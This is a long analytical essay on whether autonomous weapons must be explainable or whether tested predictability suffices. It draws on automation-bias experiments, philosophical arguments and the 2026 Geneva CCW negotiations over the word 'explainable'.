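None of this shows how often people follow bad advice in a military task. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested this with about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and a limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In most of these rounds, they then received advice from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing and training, and they randomized whether its advice was right.

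Participants changed their answers 23 percent of the time. After advice from AI, the estimated rate was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident about it.

The main measure doesn't fully support that interpretation. Changing an answer can mean following good advice as well as bad, so a lower rate of changes isn't necessarily better. Participants also found the task very hard, averaging 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, when tossing a coin would average 2.5. Someone who can barely do a task has good reason to listen to an adviser who seems competent. The value of experience does have some more direct support. Among people with little confidence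 in their own ability, those who knew more about AI used its advice more accurately.

In a follow-up in May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. In the easier rounds, where a careful participant could check the AI's advice against the picture, cadets had an estimated 8 percent chance of changing to the wrong answer when the advice was wrong (uncertainty range 4 to 12 percent). The estimate for the comparison group was 18 percent (15 to 21 percent). The ranges don't overlap, but the estimate for cadets is based on only 20 mistakes.

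Kahn and colleagues think military education and training with AI may explain the difference, but say they can't prove it. The cadets were already better at the task, getting 77 percent of the practice rounds right compared with 52 percent for the public. The analysis adjusts for this, but may not adjust for every other difference between officer cadets in 2025 and young graduates in 2022.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of these rounds, which would make undue distrust of AI a much bigger problem than undue trust. This figure is probably too high. The study counts 1,592 rounds, which is close to the expected total of about 1,560 easier rounds with AI advice (702 people with five easier rounds each, and AI advice in four of the nine conditions). It therefore seems to include rounds in which the advice only confirmed a participant's first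 answer, which would count people who were already right as having rejected the advice. Kahn and colleagues also caution that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

Their finding about testing is more relevant to transparency. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told the adviser was well tested, while the description made almost no difference to the young members of the public. Armed forces would want crews to respond this way to information about a weapon's tested limits. But the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so the cadets were responding to a claim about testing, not to good performance. Crews who take test results seriously are also more easily misled by unreliable ones.

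The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow wrong advice, yet their average trust scores were nearly the same (0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1). Asking people how much they trust AI would have revealed little of this difference.

### What the public accepts

Public surveys measure something different, namely support for military uses of AI. In January 2026 the polling company Ipsos asked 9,000 people in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States about six such uses. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports that support was lower for lethal uses than for non-lethal ones, and fell as the software took over more of the decision. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country.

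People who saw AI as beneficial were the most supportive of military AI in general, and those who favoured the use of military force were also more supportive. A principled objection to machines making life-and-death decisions mattered mainly for support of fully autonomous lethal force. To the researchers' surprise, people who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military use, perhaps because they thought their country couldn't do without it.

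Support of this kind concerns what armed forces should be allowed to do, while an operator's trust concerns whether to rely on a particular system at a particular moment. A citizen can oppose autonomous weapons however well they work, and an operator with no moral objection to them may still distrust the battery because it mislabelled two aircraft last week. Citizens don't see the operator's screen, so better explanations on it can't directly affect their opinions. Publishing the weapon's test results might affect them, but the survey summary gives little reason to assume so, since general attitudes to AI and to military force seem to matter more.

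Governments also can't infer soldiers' trust from public acceptance. *Trusted autonomous systems in defence* (2021), a King's College London report, treats the two separately. It found that public opposition drops when questions describe how a system would be used and don't frame it as a matter of life and death. It describes trust within the armed forces as underdeveloped and significantly under-researched. The West Point experiment adds some evidence, but only about students who hadn't yet become officers.

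### Short deadlines and rare mistakes

The clearest benefits so far come from showing people the software's reasons alongside its recommendation, in a display they already use. Most of the people who benefited were students judging proposals for simulated missions, though results from nuclear operators suggest that experts can benefit too. It is less clear whether explanations would help an operator with only seconds to stop an attack. Tatasciore and Loft point out in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* that time pressure can make people use automated advice less accurately and increase their workload. The aircraft task had deadlines of 7 and 10 seconds, but none of its participants saw an explanation. An operator choosing a target for the loitering munition, with several minutes to decide and her own camera picture, works in conditions closer to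 those in which explanations have helped.

Real weapons should also make mistakes much less often than the software in these experiments. An agent that is wrong in three missions out of eight keeps its users alert. No army would accept a battery with that error rate, but the operator of one that mislabels one object in a thousand may go months without seeing an error. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe this as a conundrum of automation, in which people become less likely to notice a problem and step in effectively as the system becomes more reliable. Earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite also found that people made more mistakes from automation bias when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Even if people read explanations carefully in a one-hour experiment, operators might stop reading them after the first few hundred correct labels.

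The aircraft task also differs from an override because participants who did nothing kept their own answers and had to act to follow the AI, whereas the battery's operator has to act to oppose it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they could measure only the mistakes people made by following bad advice, not those they made by failing to act. Their results may therefore apply more to semi-autonomous weapons than to supervised ones, where people might well defer to the software more often because deferring takes no effort.

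None of these experiments involved lethal decisions under realistic stress. The cadets earned extra credit worth 0.1 percent of their course. Armed forces may have run more realistic tests without publishing them. Stress might make an operator accept the software's answer because it is quick, or disregard it, as the crew of the USS Vincennes did. A more convincing experiment would put trained crews in a full simulator for several long shifts, with software that is almost always right, and then have it mislabel an airliner without warning. Half the crews would see the software's reasons, and researchers would compare how many in each group stopped the launch in time. They would also have to count how many crews wrongly stopped launches against real missiles, since an explanation that made operators hesitate over every launch would protect the airliner but might let a missile hit the airbase.

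## Is tested predictability enough without transparency?

Few soldiers could explain how the seeker in an anti-tank missile recognises a tank, and hardly anyone thinks this puts the missile outside human control. Soldiers learn in training how far it flies, what makes its seeker fail and when not to fire it. Critics of the transparency argument think the same kind of knowledge is enough for an autonomous weapon. In their view, a commander needs to know how the weapon will perform and what its limits are, but doesn't need to know how it reaches its decisions.

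The philosopher Wood (2024) defends a qualified version of this view in *Explainable AI in the military domain*. He points out that most autonomous weapons then in service contained little or no AI, such as missiles that home in on radar emissions and guns that judge an incoming object mostly by its speed and heading. A user who can reliably predict when such a weapon will work may not need to know how it works. Knowing why it fails might help her learn its limits faster, but she can recognise a situation likely to cause an accident without being an engineer.

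Wood extends the point to some opaque software. In the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest in close-range air combat, AI pilots reliably outperformed humans in several respects. Their software is almost certainly opaque, but Wood thinks mistakes about targets are much less likely in air combat between fighter jets than in most other combat.

Older weapons are a limited precedent. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) argues that AI-powered weapons need their own rules, partly because they may misclassify targets in unfamiliar conditions. Wood also assumes that states act in good faith, set their weapons to hold fire in uncertain cases, and don't let the software keep learning in battle, so his argument is less reassuring about a state that tests too little.

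### The engineer and the dog handler

Wood accepts that explanations help engineers build software and repair it after a mistake, but he thinks they help its users much less. If nobody is watching the weapon, nobody can read its explanations during the mission. Explanations given before launch wouldn't help much either, because what the weapon does may depend on the light, the temperature and the viewing angle. A list of every relevant combination would be too long to use, and a short list might omit the one that matters.

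Wood worries that explanations will give false confidence to an operator who is watching the system. He cites a case from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which software produced two heat maps for one photograph of a dog. One showed the evidence that it was a Siberian husky and the other showed the evidence that it was a transverse flute, but the maps looked almost the same. An operator who has seen such maps accompany many good decisions may come to treat a map as a justification. A richer explanation would take longer to read and might require a computer scientist's training to understand.

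Wood also fears that armed forces will treat explainability as a box to tick. If a weapon provides explanations, they may assume that anyone can operate it, or that a crew trained on one system can switch to another. He gives no example of this happening. The fear of false confidence has more support, because in some of the experiments explanations made people agree with bad advice as well as good.

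Instead of explanations, Wood wants each opaque weapon, or small group of linked weapons, to have a dedicated handler who trains with it as a soldier trains with a combat dog. Nobody can inspect a dog's mind, but a good handler knows when the dog will behave. Wood can distinguish six kinds of sniffing by his own dog, Buddy, including one that means Buddy knows there is food nearby and hopes to reach it first. Wood could write in a guide for strangers that this kind is faster and more frantic, but they wouldn't know what it was faster than. An animal psychologist might understand dogs in general much better than the handler does and still be worse at predicting this one.

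The comparison with a dog handler fits a reusable drone better than a munition that destroys itself, because the munition's handler would have to practise with other units that run the same software. This could be an advantage, since identical copies should behave alike in the same conditions, whereas two dogs may not. But a software update could make much of the handler's experience obsolete. A weapon's behaviour in a new situation is also harder to predict than a dog's. People know hunger and fear from their own lives, which helps them guess what a dog will do in a strange place, but they have no such insight into an image classifier.

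Wood's discussion of the USS Vincennes shows that it matters which kind of transparency is meant. He blames the ship's shooting-down of an Iranian airliner on poor teamwork between people and machines, not on opaque software. He seems right about the software's reasoning. But the captain's large screens left out the airliner's altitude, which the system had already measured. Showing it to him might have saved the aircraft, even if an explanation of the system's calculations would not have.

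### Which decisions need reasons?

The philosopher Scott Robbins thinks that people who demand explainable AI direct the demand at the wrong thing. In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (2019), he says the need for an explanation comes from the decision and the harm it could do, regardless of who or what decides. He expects his daughter to explain herself when she hits her brother, but when she suddenly starts to dance, "I don't know" is a perfectly good answer.

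Some opaque software is therefore unobjectionable. Robbins describes a program that monitors emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It was right 93 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for human operators, and was about 30 seconds faster on average. Since it only alerts a person who is already handling the call, he would judge it by its accuracy without requiring an explanation for each alert.

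Robbins's argument doesn't support relying on tested predictability for weapons, because he counts targeting among the decisions that do need justifying reasons. He also holds that machine learning shouldn't make any such decision. Explainable machine learning doesn't solve the problem, he argues, because a person can check the software's reasons only if they already know which considerations are acceptable. In that case, engineers can write those considerations into ordinary software and don't need machine learning. On this view, the loitering munition would have to select targets by written rules or leave the choice to a person, which is a stricter requirement than most transparency rules impose.

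People can often recognise a good reason without being able to turn it into a rule. An officer knows that a gun barrel is evidence of a tank and that the grass beneath it is not. But it is extremely hard to write rules that find a gun barrel in a blurred image, from any angle and in any weather, which is why engineers use machine learning for the task. The officer could therefore check an explanation that mentions a barrel, even though nobody could replace the network with rules.

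A defender of tested predictability might also accept that an attack needs reasons but say that the commander supplies them. She attacks a column of tanks because of what it is about to do, and the munition's software only carries out her decision. This argument holds as long as her reasons cover whatever the munition hits. If it hits a lorry ten kilometres away that she knew nothing about, her reasons for attacking the tanks don't justify that strike.

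### Doctors, scientists and soldiers

The critics take some of their best examples from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. A plausible theory about how breast cancer returns led surgeons to remove far more tissue than necessary, until clinical trials refuted it. Some medical ethicists conclude that where people understand little about causes, careful testing should count for more than explanation. A hospital that picks a less accurate diagnostic system because doctors can follow its reasoning may leave some patients' diseases undetected.

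These critics have called the preference for explainable systems a possible "lethal prejudice". In reply, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard's *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (2022) points out that clinicians may prefer a system they can interpret to a more accurate one that they can't. Designers have to take this preference seriously, because even an accurate system saves nobody if doctors refuse to use it. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* adds that even approximate explanations can make clinicians and AI more accurate together. Both replies accept that accuracy matters, but they consider the combined accuracy of the doctor and the software.

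Applying the medical argument to weapons also requires more than it first seems to. Its defenders would restrict each system to tasks for which trials have validated it and repeat the trials when clinical practice changes. Hospitals can usually do this because next year's patients will resemble this year's and are not trying to defeat the software, but armed forces can expect their opponents to try to defeat theirs.

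Another reply to the demand for transparency is that people are opaque too. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, makes this point about AI in science. A scientist who classifies images can't guarantee that only relevant features influenced her, because irrelevant ones can affect people without their noticing. It can still be rational to trust her classifications. Similarly, a soldier who explains why he fired at a car may be sincere but wrong.

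This is a good argument against requiring complete transparency, since no human decision would meet that requirement. But it doesn't show that a test record is enough, because armies rely on more than a soldier's record. Officers know how he trained and roughly what he cares about, they can question him, and a court can try him. Officers also have long experience of the mistakes that tired or frightened people make.

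Soldiers' mistakes are also less uniform. Suppose that 1,000 soldiers and 1,000 munitions each have a 1 percent chance of mistaking a civilian lorry for a tank. We would expect ten mistakes from each group. But the munitions run the same software, so a decoy or an unusual lorry that fools one will probably fool many of the others. An enemy who discovers the weakness can exploit it across the whole stock, which is much harder with 1,000 people.

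### What 300 trials can prove

If a commander is to rely on tests, she needs to know how much a good result proves. Imagine that the air-defence battery's makers run a number of independent trials in the same conditions and the software makes no mistakes. Its true failure rate could still be above zero. A common way to express the remaining doubt is the 95 percent upper bound, which is the failure rate at which so long a run without mistakes would happen only 5 percent of the time. With *n* trials and a failure rate of *p*:

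**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n when n is large**

The last column of the table applies each bound to a battery that tracks 500 airliners a day.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound | Mislabelled airliners at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | About 48 a day |
| 300 | 1.0% | About 5 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | One every two days |

These are upper bounds, and the true rate may be far lower. But 300 trials without a failure would not rule out a weapon too dangerous to use near an airport. To bring the bound down to one airliner a year, the makers would need about 547,000 trials without a failure. They could run that many in a simulator, but the bound would then apply only to the weapon's performance in simulation.

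The trials also have to be independent. If the testers fly the same ten aircraft past the battery 30 times each, and the software always treats a given aircraft the same way, they have effectively run ten trials, and the bound is 26 percent.

Changed conditions are a worse problem, because the bound applies only to conditions like those of the trials. Suppose that in battle 10 percent of objects are of a sort that nobody tested, such as a new decoy or an airliner with a damaged transponder. The tests put no limit on the failure rate for these objects, so in the worst case the software gets them all wrong. After 300 perfect trials, the bound on the overall failure rate would be:

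**(0.9 × 1%) + (0.1 × 100%) = 10.9%**

After 3,000 perfect trials it would be 10.1 percent. Ten times as much testing would hardly help, because all of it would cover the conditions the makers already understand best.

An enemy can also increase the share of untested situations. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes an experiment in which researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, and object-recognition software identified the apple as an iPod. Tests on thousands of unlabelled apples would not have revealed this weakness. An enemy might similarly hide a bomb from a clearance robot by writing "soccer ball" on it.

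A source with an excellent record can still mislead. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, imagines a tank crew about to fire at a building. Their usually reliable data feed warns of civilians in front of it, but the enemy has secretly replaced the feed with a false one. By coincidence, there really are civilians there. Given the feed's record, the crew are right to believe the warning, and it happens to be true. But they would have believed it even if the street had been empty, and the enemy could just as easily have shown them an empty street when it was full of people.

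Defenders of testing can answer that makers should test in more varied conditions, hire people to attack the software, and forbid its use in conditions they haven't tested. These measures would help, but UNIDIR, announcing a report by Arthur Holland Michel on data problems in autonomous systems, warned that some of these systems' failures are both inevitable and impossible to anticipate. Somebody also has to judge which new conditions are similar enough to the tested ones, and this depends on what the software responds to. For example, if a network relies on the ground beneath a vehicle, results from tests on grass might not hold on concrete.

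### When one can replace the other

Holland Michel's earlier report, *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), starts from the common view that AI should do what people expect and do it for intelligible reasons. A system can meet one of these demands without the other.

Wood quotes one of the report's examples, a drone that maps a network of tunnels. The drone may be exceptionally reliable, and engineers may be able to foresee how it will respond to any obstacle. But even if the people who send it in understood it perfectly, they couldn't know exactly what it would do, because they don't know what it will find. Wood replies that the same is true of a soldier sent into the tunnels, or even of a very simple computer program. He says what matters is whether people can predict how the drone will respond to each thing it might encounter.

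That is a better test, but it again raises the question of how people can know. If the drone follows written rules, an engineer can see from the code that it will turn round at a dead end. If a neural network steers it, she has to infer this from trials, and her inference is weaker for tunnels unlike those in the trials. Article 36 goes further, arguing that people lose predictability without a sufficient understanding of a system. This seems too strong for a weapon confined to familiar surroundings, but roughly right for one that enters unfamiliar ones.

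Tested predictability can replace understanding when a commander can keep the weapon's surroundings close to those of the trials. Tight limits on area and time can make up for a lack of understanding, as Kwik argued, provided testers have tried the weapon in similar surroundings and against likely decoys.

Understanding can replace predictability when somebody is watching and has time to act. With a live link, the tunnel drone's operator doesn't need to foresee its route if she can see at each junction where it is about to go and why. If it heads for a room where she knows civilians are sheltering, she can stop it. Once the link fails, she can no longer see its choices or stop it, and only what people learned beforehand is of any use.

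When a weapon is alone in an unfamiliar place, nobody can follow what it is doing, and its test record may not apply. Holland Michel's report considers how much predictability and transparency a given use requires, but according to *Mystery Machines*, UNIDIR's press release for the report, it was not clear how anyone could measure or enforce such thresholds. A rule requiring "sufficient" predictability would therefore be no easier to apply than one requiring "sufficient" transparency.

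### What a transparency rule would cost

Allowing only explainable weapons into service could exclude some of the most accurate ones. Robbins mentions a widespread view that engineers have to trade explainability against performance. The loss in performance is probably small for tasks that written rules handle well, such as identifying a fast missile.

Whether the loss of accuracy matters depends partly on whether an operator reviews the targets. Suppose, with invented figures, that in 1,000 attacks an opaque munition would pick the wrong target 20 times and a more explainable one 50 times. If nobody reviews the targets, the explainable munition causes 30 more mistaken attacks. If an operator checks every target, she sees only a label from the opaque munition and catches 2 of its 20 mistakes, so 18 get through. The explainable munition gives reasons she can compare with the camera picture,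 and she catches 35 of its 50 mistakes, so 15 get through. The explainable munition is then slightly safer, but only because she catches more than 32 of its mistakes, and no published experiment shows that operators would do that well in combat. A full comparison would also count the lawful attacks she wrongly stops.

Transparency may also help the enemy. An enemy who learns that a munition identifies tanks by their gun barrels can fit false barrels to lorries or cover the real ones on tanks. This is a strong reason not to publish how a weapon works, and perhaps not to store detailed explanations on a drone that the enemy may capture, but it is a weak reason to withhold the same information from a tester with a security clearance. Secrecy also doesn't fully protect the weapon, since an enemy can try different decoys and watch what it attacks.

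Keeping such information secret also has drawbacks. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on transparency and military AI, notes how little governments disclose about the systems used in places such as Ukraine and Gaza. Outsiders then have to take a government's word for how well a system works, whether it offers test results or explanations. Anyone who says testing is enough should therefore want at least some independent person to see the tests.

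The time an operator spends reading is also a drawback, but it matters most when she has only seconds to act, and a rule could exempt such cases.

If opaque weapons would save civilians, a ban on them would be hard to defend. *The irresponsibility of not using AI in the military* (2023) argues that the debate focuses too much on the risks of AI in attacks and should also weigh human weaknesses and the ways AI might perform better. The argument is sound in principle. If a weapon hit half as many civilians as the alternative, a state would need a very good reason to give those civilians for rejecting it only because nobody could explain its choices.

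There is little public evidence that such weapons exist. The Australian Army Research Centre reports that people assume "vision AI", which detects, tracks and labels things on a soldier's screen, will reduce mistakes and improve ethical decisions in battle, but that little empirical evidence supports this. Accuracy on test images doesn't provide that evidence, because it doesn't account for the enemy's deceptions or the number of civilians near each target. A lower rate of mistakes per attack also doesn't guarantee less harm. If a munition makes half as many mistakes per attack but commanders use it three times as often, the number of mistaken attacks rises by half.

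Supporters of a strict rule also can't show that explainable weapons harm fewer civilians, which weakens their case. A state could reasonably ask anyone seeking an exemption for a more accurate opaque weapon to demonstrate the benefit in realistic trials against a capable opposing team, and to compare the weapon with the best explainable alternative.

### Narrower claims

Critics of the transparency argument can still maintain that people don't always need an explanation of each decision to control a weapon. An extensively tested opaque munition, used over an empty sea with firm limits on where it can go, seems at least as controllable as many older missiles. But to rely on a good test record, critics need to state the conditions in which it holds and have some means of keeping the weapon within them.

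Supporters of transparency can still argue that somebody must understand what the software responds to before anyone uses it in conditions that differ from the trials. The need grows as the surroundings become more varied and the enemy more inventive. That person will usually be an engineer or a tester, and doesn't have to understand the software completely. Wood could accept much of this, since he wants engineers to have explanations wherever possible.

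The two sides would still disagree about an air-defence battery that has to move to a site next to a civilian airport. A critic would run new trials there and permit automatic mode once the results were good enough. A supporter would point out that the trials can include only a limited number of airliners and hardly any real missiles, and would want to know what the software uses to tell them apart before relying on the results. If the available methods can't establish that reliably for a particular network, the supporter would keep the battery out of automatic mode, however good the trial results were.

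## Have states agreed that autonomous weapons must be explainable?

States have not agreed that autonomous weapons must be explainable. The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons spent three years in Geneva drafting elements of a possible instrument on these weapons. At least two drafts contained the word "explainable", and each time a later draft dropped it. According to the chair of the talks, the text they adopted on 4 September 2026 requires instead that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects. The text is not a treaty and is not legally binding.

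The expert group works by consensus, so a single delegation can keep a word out. The word's removal shows only that the chair didn't expect every government to accept the word, not that most governments think explanations are unnecessary.

### One word, in and out

Acheson (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, describes an online consultation that the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, held for observers on 28 January 2026. That month, Human Rights Watch asked for a missing clause to be restored to the draft. Under the clause, states would have ensured that a weapon's effects were "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for their use". The organisation considered these qualities essential to meaningful human control, but didn't say which delegation had wanted the clause removed.

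| Version | What it contained |
|---|---|
| Before December 2025 | Effects "predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" |
| 18 December 2025 | None of the four words. Effects that users can adequately anticipate and control |
| Start of September 2026 | All four words again |
| 3 September 2026 | "Predictable", "reliable" and "traceable", but not "explainable" |
| 4 September 2026 (adopted) | Use and anticipated effects that people can understand, in the chair's summary |

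The clause that Human Rights Watch wanted restored was less demanding than it sounds, because it concerned the weapon's effects rather than its decisions. A commander who knows that a munition's seeker confuses tractors with armoured vehicles at dusk can explain why an evening attack hit a tractor. That doesn't explain why the software confuses the two, but the word "adequately" left open whether such a partial explanation was enough.

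The December draft by the GGE on LAWS kept much of the clause's purpose. It called on states to ensure, through testing, guidance and training, that people understand a weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects, and it called for understandable interfaces. Wood, who thinks users need to know a weapon's limits more than its reasoning, could have accepted nearly all of this. The draft did not address why a weapon produces a particular output.

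In 2025, the campaign group Article 36 called "context-appropriate human judgment and control" an "overarching shorthand", according to Reaching Critical Will. The group argued that the phrase gets its meaning from specific rules on the weapon's surroundings and on how well people understand the weapon. On that view, deleting a clause about understanding removes part of what the states mean by control.

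### The argument in the last week

Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement from 1 September, lists the four words among the parts of the draft that states should keep. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript whose wording may not be exact, records the next day's debate.

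Mexico welcomed predictability, explainability and traceability as foundations for meaningful human control and accountability. Peru said that people must fully understand what these systems can and cannot do, and that traceable and explainable effects were key to complying with the law. Ukraine defended only predictability and reliability, which it called common sense because any responsible user of a weapon would want both.

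Australia found it difficult to use words that have separate technical meanings. It thought a weapon should be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgment, so it supported a qualifier such as "adequately". Singapore agreed, and noted that the United Arab Emirates and others were still asking what standard of predictability and reliability the text required.

Britain observed that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" have no distinct legal meaning, though engineers and earlier policy statements use them widely. It objected specifically to "traceable", which a diplomat might take to mean tracing an attack back to the person who ordered it. In AI, the word usually refers to reconstructing a system's life cycle, its data and the logic behind its outputs. Because this is so close to explainability, Britain suggested that the text simply refer to explainability.

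The revised draft of 3 September did the reverse, keeping "traceable" and dropping "explainable". According to a United Nations transcript, the chair said when presenting it that some delegations didn't regard the paragraph's terms as agreed terms of international humanitarian law, or as having a shared interpretation. He added that the paragraph was very important to a large number of others. He named neither group, and he didn't explain in his presentation why the draft dropped only one of the four words.

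The legal objection is reasonable, because nobody has tested what "explainable" would require of a missile. "Excessive" civilian harm is also a vague standard, but courts and military manuals have worked on it for decades. Yet the same objection applies to "predictable" and "traceable", which stayed in the draft. The delegations that objected may also have had a practical reason. A government that wants weapons with machine-learning software can promise to test them thoroughly, but its engineers may be unable to explain the software's outputs. This is only a guess.

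Another United Nations transcript shows that three speakers protested that afternoon. Chile was concerned that the draft no longer treated explainability like the other three qualities, though it was ready to join the consensus. Stop Killer Robots said that explainability had always been part of the measures that make a weapon sufficiently understood. This wasn't quite right, since the December draft had not included the word.

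A speaker from Nottingham University proposed defining all four terms:

| Term | Proposed meaning |
|---|---|
| Traceability | Recording, keeping and reconstructing the weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour |
| Reliability | The probability that it functions correctly and has the anticipated effects |
| Predictability | Reliably anticipating its outputs, behaviour and performance in foreseeable conditions |
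| Explainability | Understanding its inputs, outputs, behaviour and performance in foreseeable conditions |

The definitions address the complaint that the words have no shared meaning, but the definition of explainability doesn't mention reasons. A crew that had studied the air-defence battery's test results might count as understanding its outputs in foreseeable conditions without knowing why it labels any particular track a missile. States could therefore adopt "explainable" with this definition and still disagree about whether the battery has to provide reasons for its outputs.

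The word they kept, "traceable", may matter more than it seems. Britain takes it to mean that someone can reconstruct the logic behind a weapon's output, which is close to what supporters of explainability want for investigators. Nottingham's reading requires only a detailed log. Either standard would be hard to meet with a munition that destroys itself on impact.

### What the adopted report requires

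The group adopted its report on the evening of 4 September. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) quotes the Dutch foreign minister's announcement that 128 states had reached consensus, and notes that the text was not yet public. In den Bosch summarised the report the following week for the committee preparing November's Review Conference, which the convention's parties hold every five years. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he said that the measures for reducing risk were "underpinned" by a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances.

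The December draft said that states should ensure that people understand a weapon's capabilities and effects. The chair weakened this to "can understand" on 3 September because, he explained, understanding is difficult to ensure. An army that wrote a clear manual for the battery might meet the newer wording even if the crew never read it, although the drafts dealt with training separately.

Neither the chair's summary nor the delegations' comments on the result quote the adopted clause, so it is unclear from them whether "predictable", "reliable" and "traceable" remained after the last night of negotiations, or whether "explainable" was restored. France said afterwards that some elements were absent and needed more work, including the technical characteristics of tests and evaluations, so the clauses on testing may have become even weaker. The report itself, which UNODA (the UN Office for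 Disarmament Affairs) lists as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, would show the final wording.

The December draft leaves a similar gap on override. States should ensure that people can deactivate these weapons in time "and/or" that the weapons can destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves. Because of the "and/or", a munition with a self-destruct timer and no radio link would comply, even though nobody could stop it before the timer ran out. At the start of the final week, Human Rights Watch still counted the ability to deactivate or neutralise a weapon among the components of human control in the draft.

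By 3 September, Stop Killer Robots feared that governments could read the measures for human control as optional. It also objected to the words "as feasible" in a neighbouring paragraph. Sri Lanka said this phrase would turn a legal duty into an operational preference and might excuse unmonitored attacks whenever fighting is intense. For example, the operator of the air-defence battery has no time to veto a shot at a fast missile, so a government could say that human intervention isn't feasible. It could say the same about a drone that hunts radars beyond radio range, although the government chose to send the drone where nobody could reach it.

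The chair said the adopted report includes measures on how people exercise control, but he didn't list them. Italy said that people may exercise control "directly or indirectly". In this sense, a commander who sets a munition's area and time limit before launch could be exercising control even with no way to call it back. Panama regretted that the report lacked some guidance on how to apply human judgment and control in practice.

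The wording on control had also changed during the week, from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". Human Rights Watch wanted the word "human" attached to both nouns, in case someone argued that a machine could provide the control. Greece also preferred the old order but, according to a United Nations transcript, accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

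A few hours before the adoption, Türkiye stated for the record that the text does not require constant human control, and that the report should not be read as requiring anyone to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. The United Nations transcript shows no reply from other delegations, though silence at that stage needn't mean agreement. Türkiye's reading would matter to a country that buys a munition from abroad. Its lawyers have to judge whether the weapon is lawful, and on that reading the report would not help them obtain even an inventory of the training data.

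### Prohibiting unpredictable weapons

The drafts were stricter about predictability than about explainability. The December text prohibits using an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires in the circumstances. The drafts listed explainability only among measures to support control or reduce risk, and none made a weapon unlawful for lacking it.

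Whether the prohibition applies depends on where the weapon is used. The battery might be lawful on its desert range and unlawful beside the airport if its crew couldn't foresee what it would do there. But a state would usually apply the rule to its own weapons, and the draft didn't specify how much testing the state needed to do before it could say it had anticipated their effects.

After the Review Conference, the International Committee of the Red Cross again urged states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to restrict the rest, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Its main concern is civilians, and it warns that the rules protecting them are hard to comply with because these weapons' effects are difficult to predict and limit, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer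 robots'?* (2026).

In its 2021 position, the ICRC proposed prohibiting unpredictable autonomous weapons, which it defined as those designed or used in such a way that people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain their effects. The test therefore includes explanation, but as in the clause that disappeared from the Geneva draft, people have to explain the weapon's effects. An opaque munition could pass if its users had tested it thoroughly and confined it to an empty stretch of sea. The proposal would probably prohibit using the same munition over a city, where nobody could predict which objects it would mistake for a tank.

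Russia and the United States wanted changes to the draft's prohibitions. Russia preferred "must not be used" to "it is prohibited", and described the difference as one of style. Norway agreed that the meaning was more or less the same but thought a prohibition should be recognisable as one. Austria, Cuba, Switzerland and others supported a prohibition because they want an instrument that bans some weapons outright and regulates the rest. The United States had what it called technical concerns about the paragraph on effects that users can't anticipate, and said this paragraph overlapped with others.

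France said after the adoption that the report contains clear prohibitions, but it is uncertain whether this is one of them. The paragraph on legal reviews was number 38 in the draft of 3 September and number 37 in Türkiye's statement a day later, so the negotiators had removed or merged at least one earlier paragraph.

### Two declarations outside Geneva

Some governments have gone further on explanation in non-binding declarations. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and dozens of states have endorsed it. It covers military AI in general. Its signatories say that the methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation behind these systems should be transparent to their own defence personnel and open to audit by them. They also promise appropriate safeguards against failure, such as the ability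 to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Both commitments closely resemble American policy and have the same limits. Good design records could satisfy the first, and the second covers only unintended behaviour.

The blueprint from the 2024 summit in Seoul on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) comes closer to the argument that control requires transparency. It states that relevant personnel should be able to adequately understand, explain, trace and trust the *outputs* of military AI, and that efforts to improve explainability should continue. An output could be the label on a single radar track, so this goes beyond explaining a weapon's general effects. But the words "relevant" and "adequately" let each government decide who must be able to explain what, and the call for further efforts implies that engineers can't yet explain everything. About 60 states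 endorsed the blueprint, but China did not. Governments can agree on the word "explainability" more easily when reluctant ones can be left out than when each has a veto.

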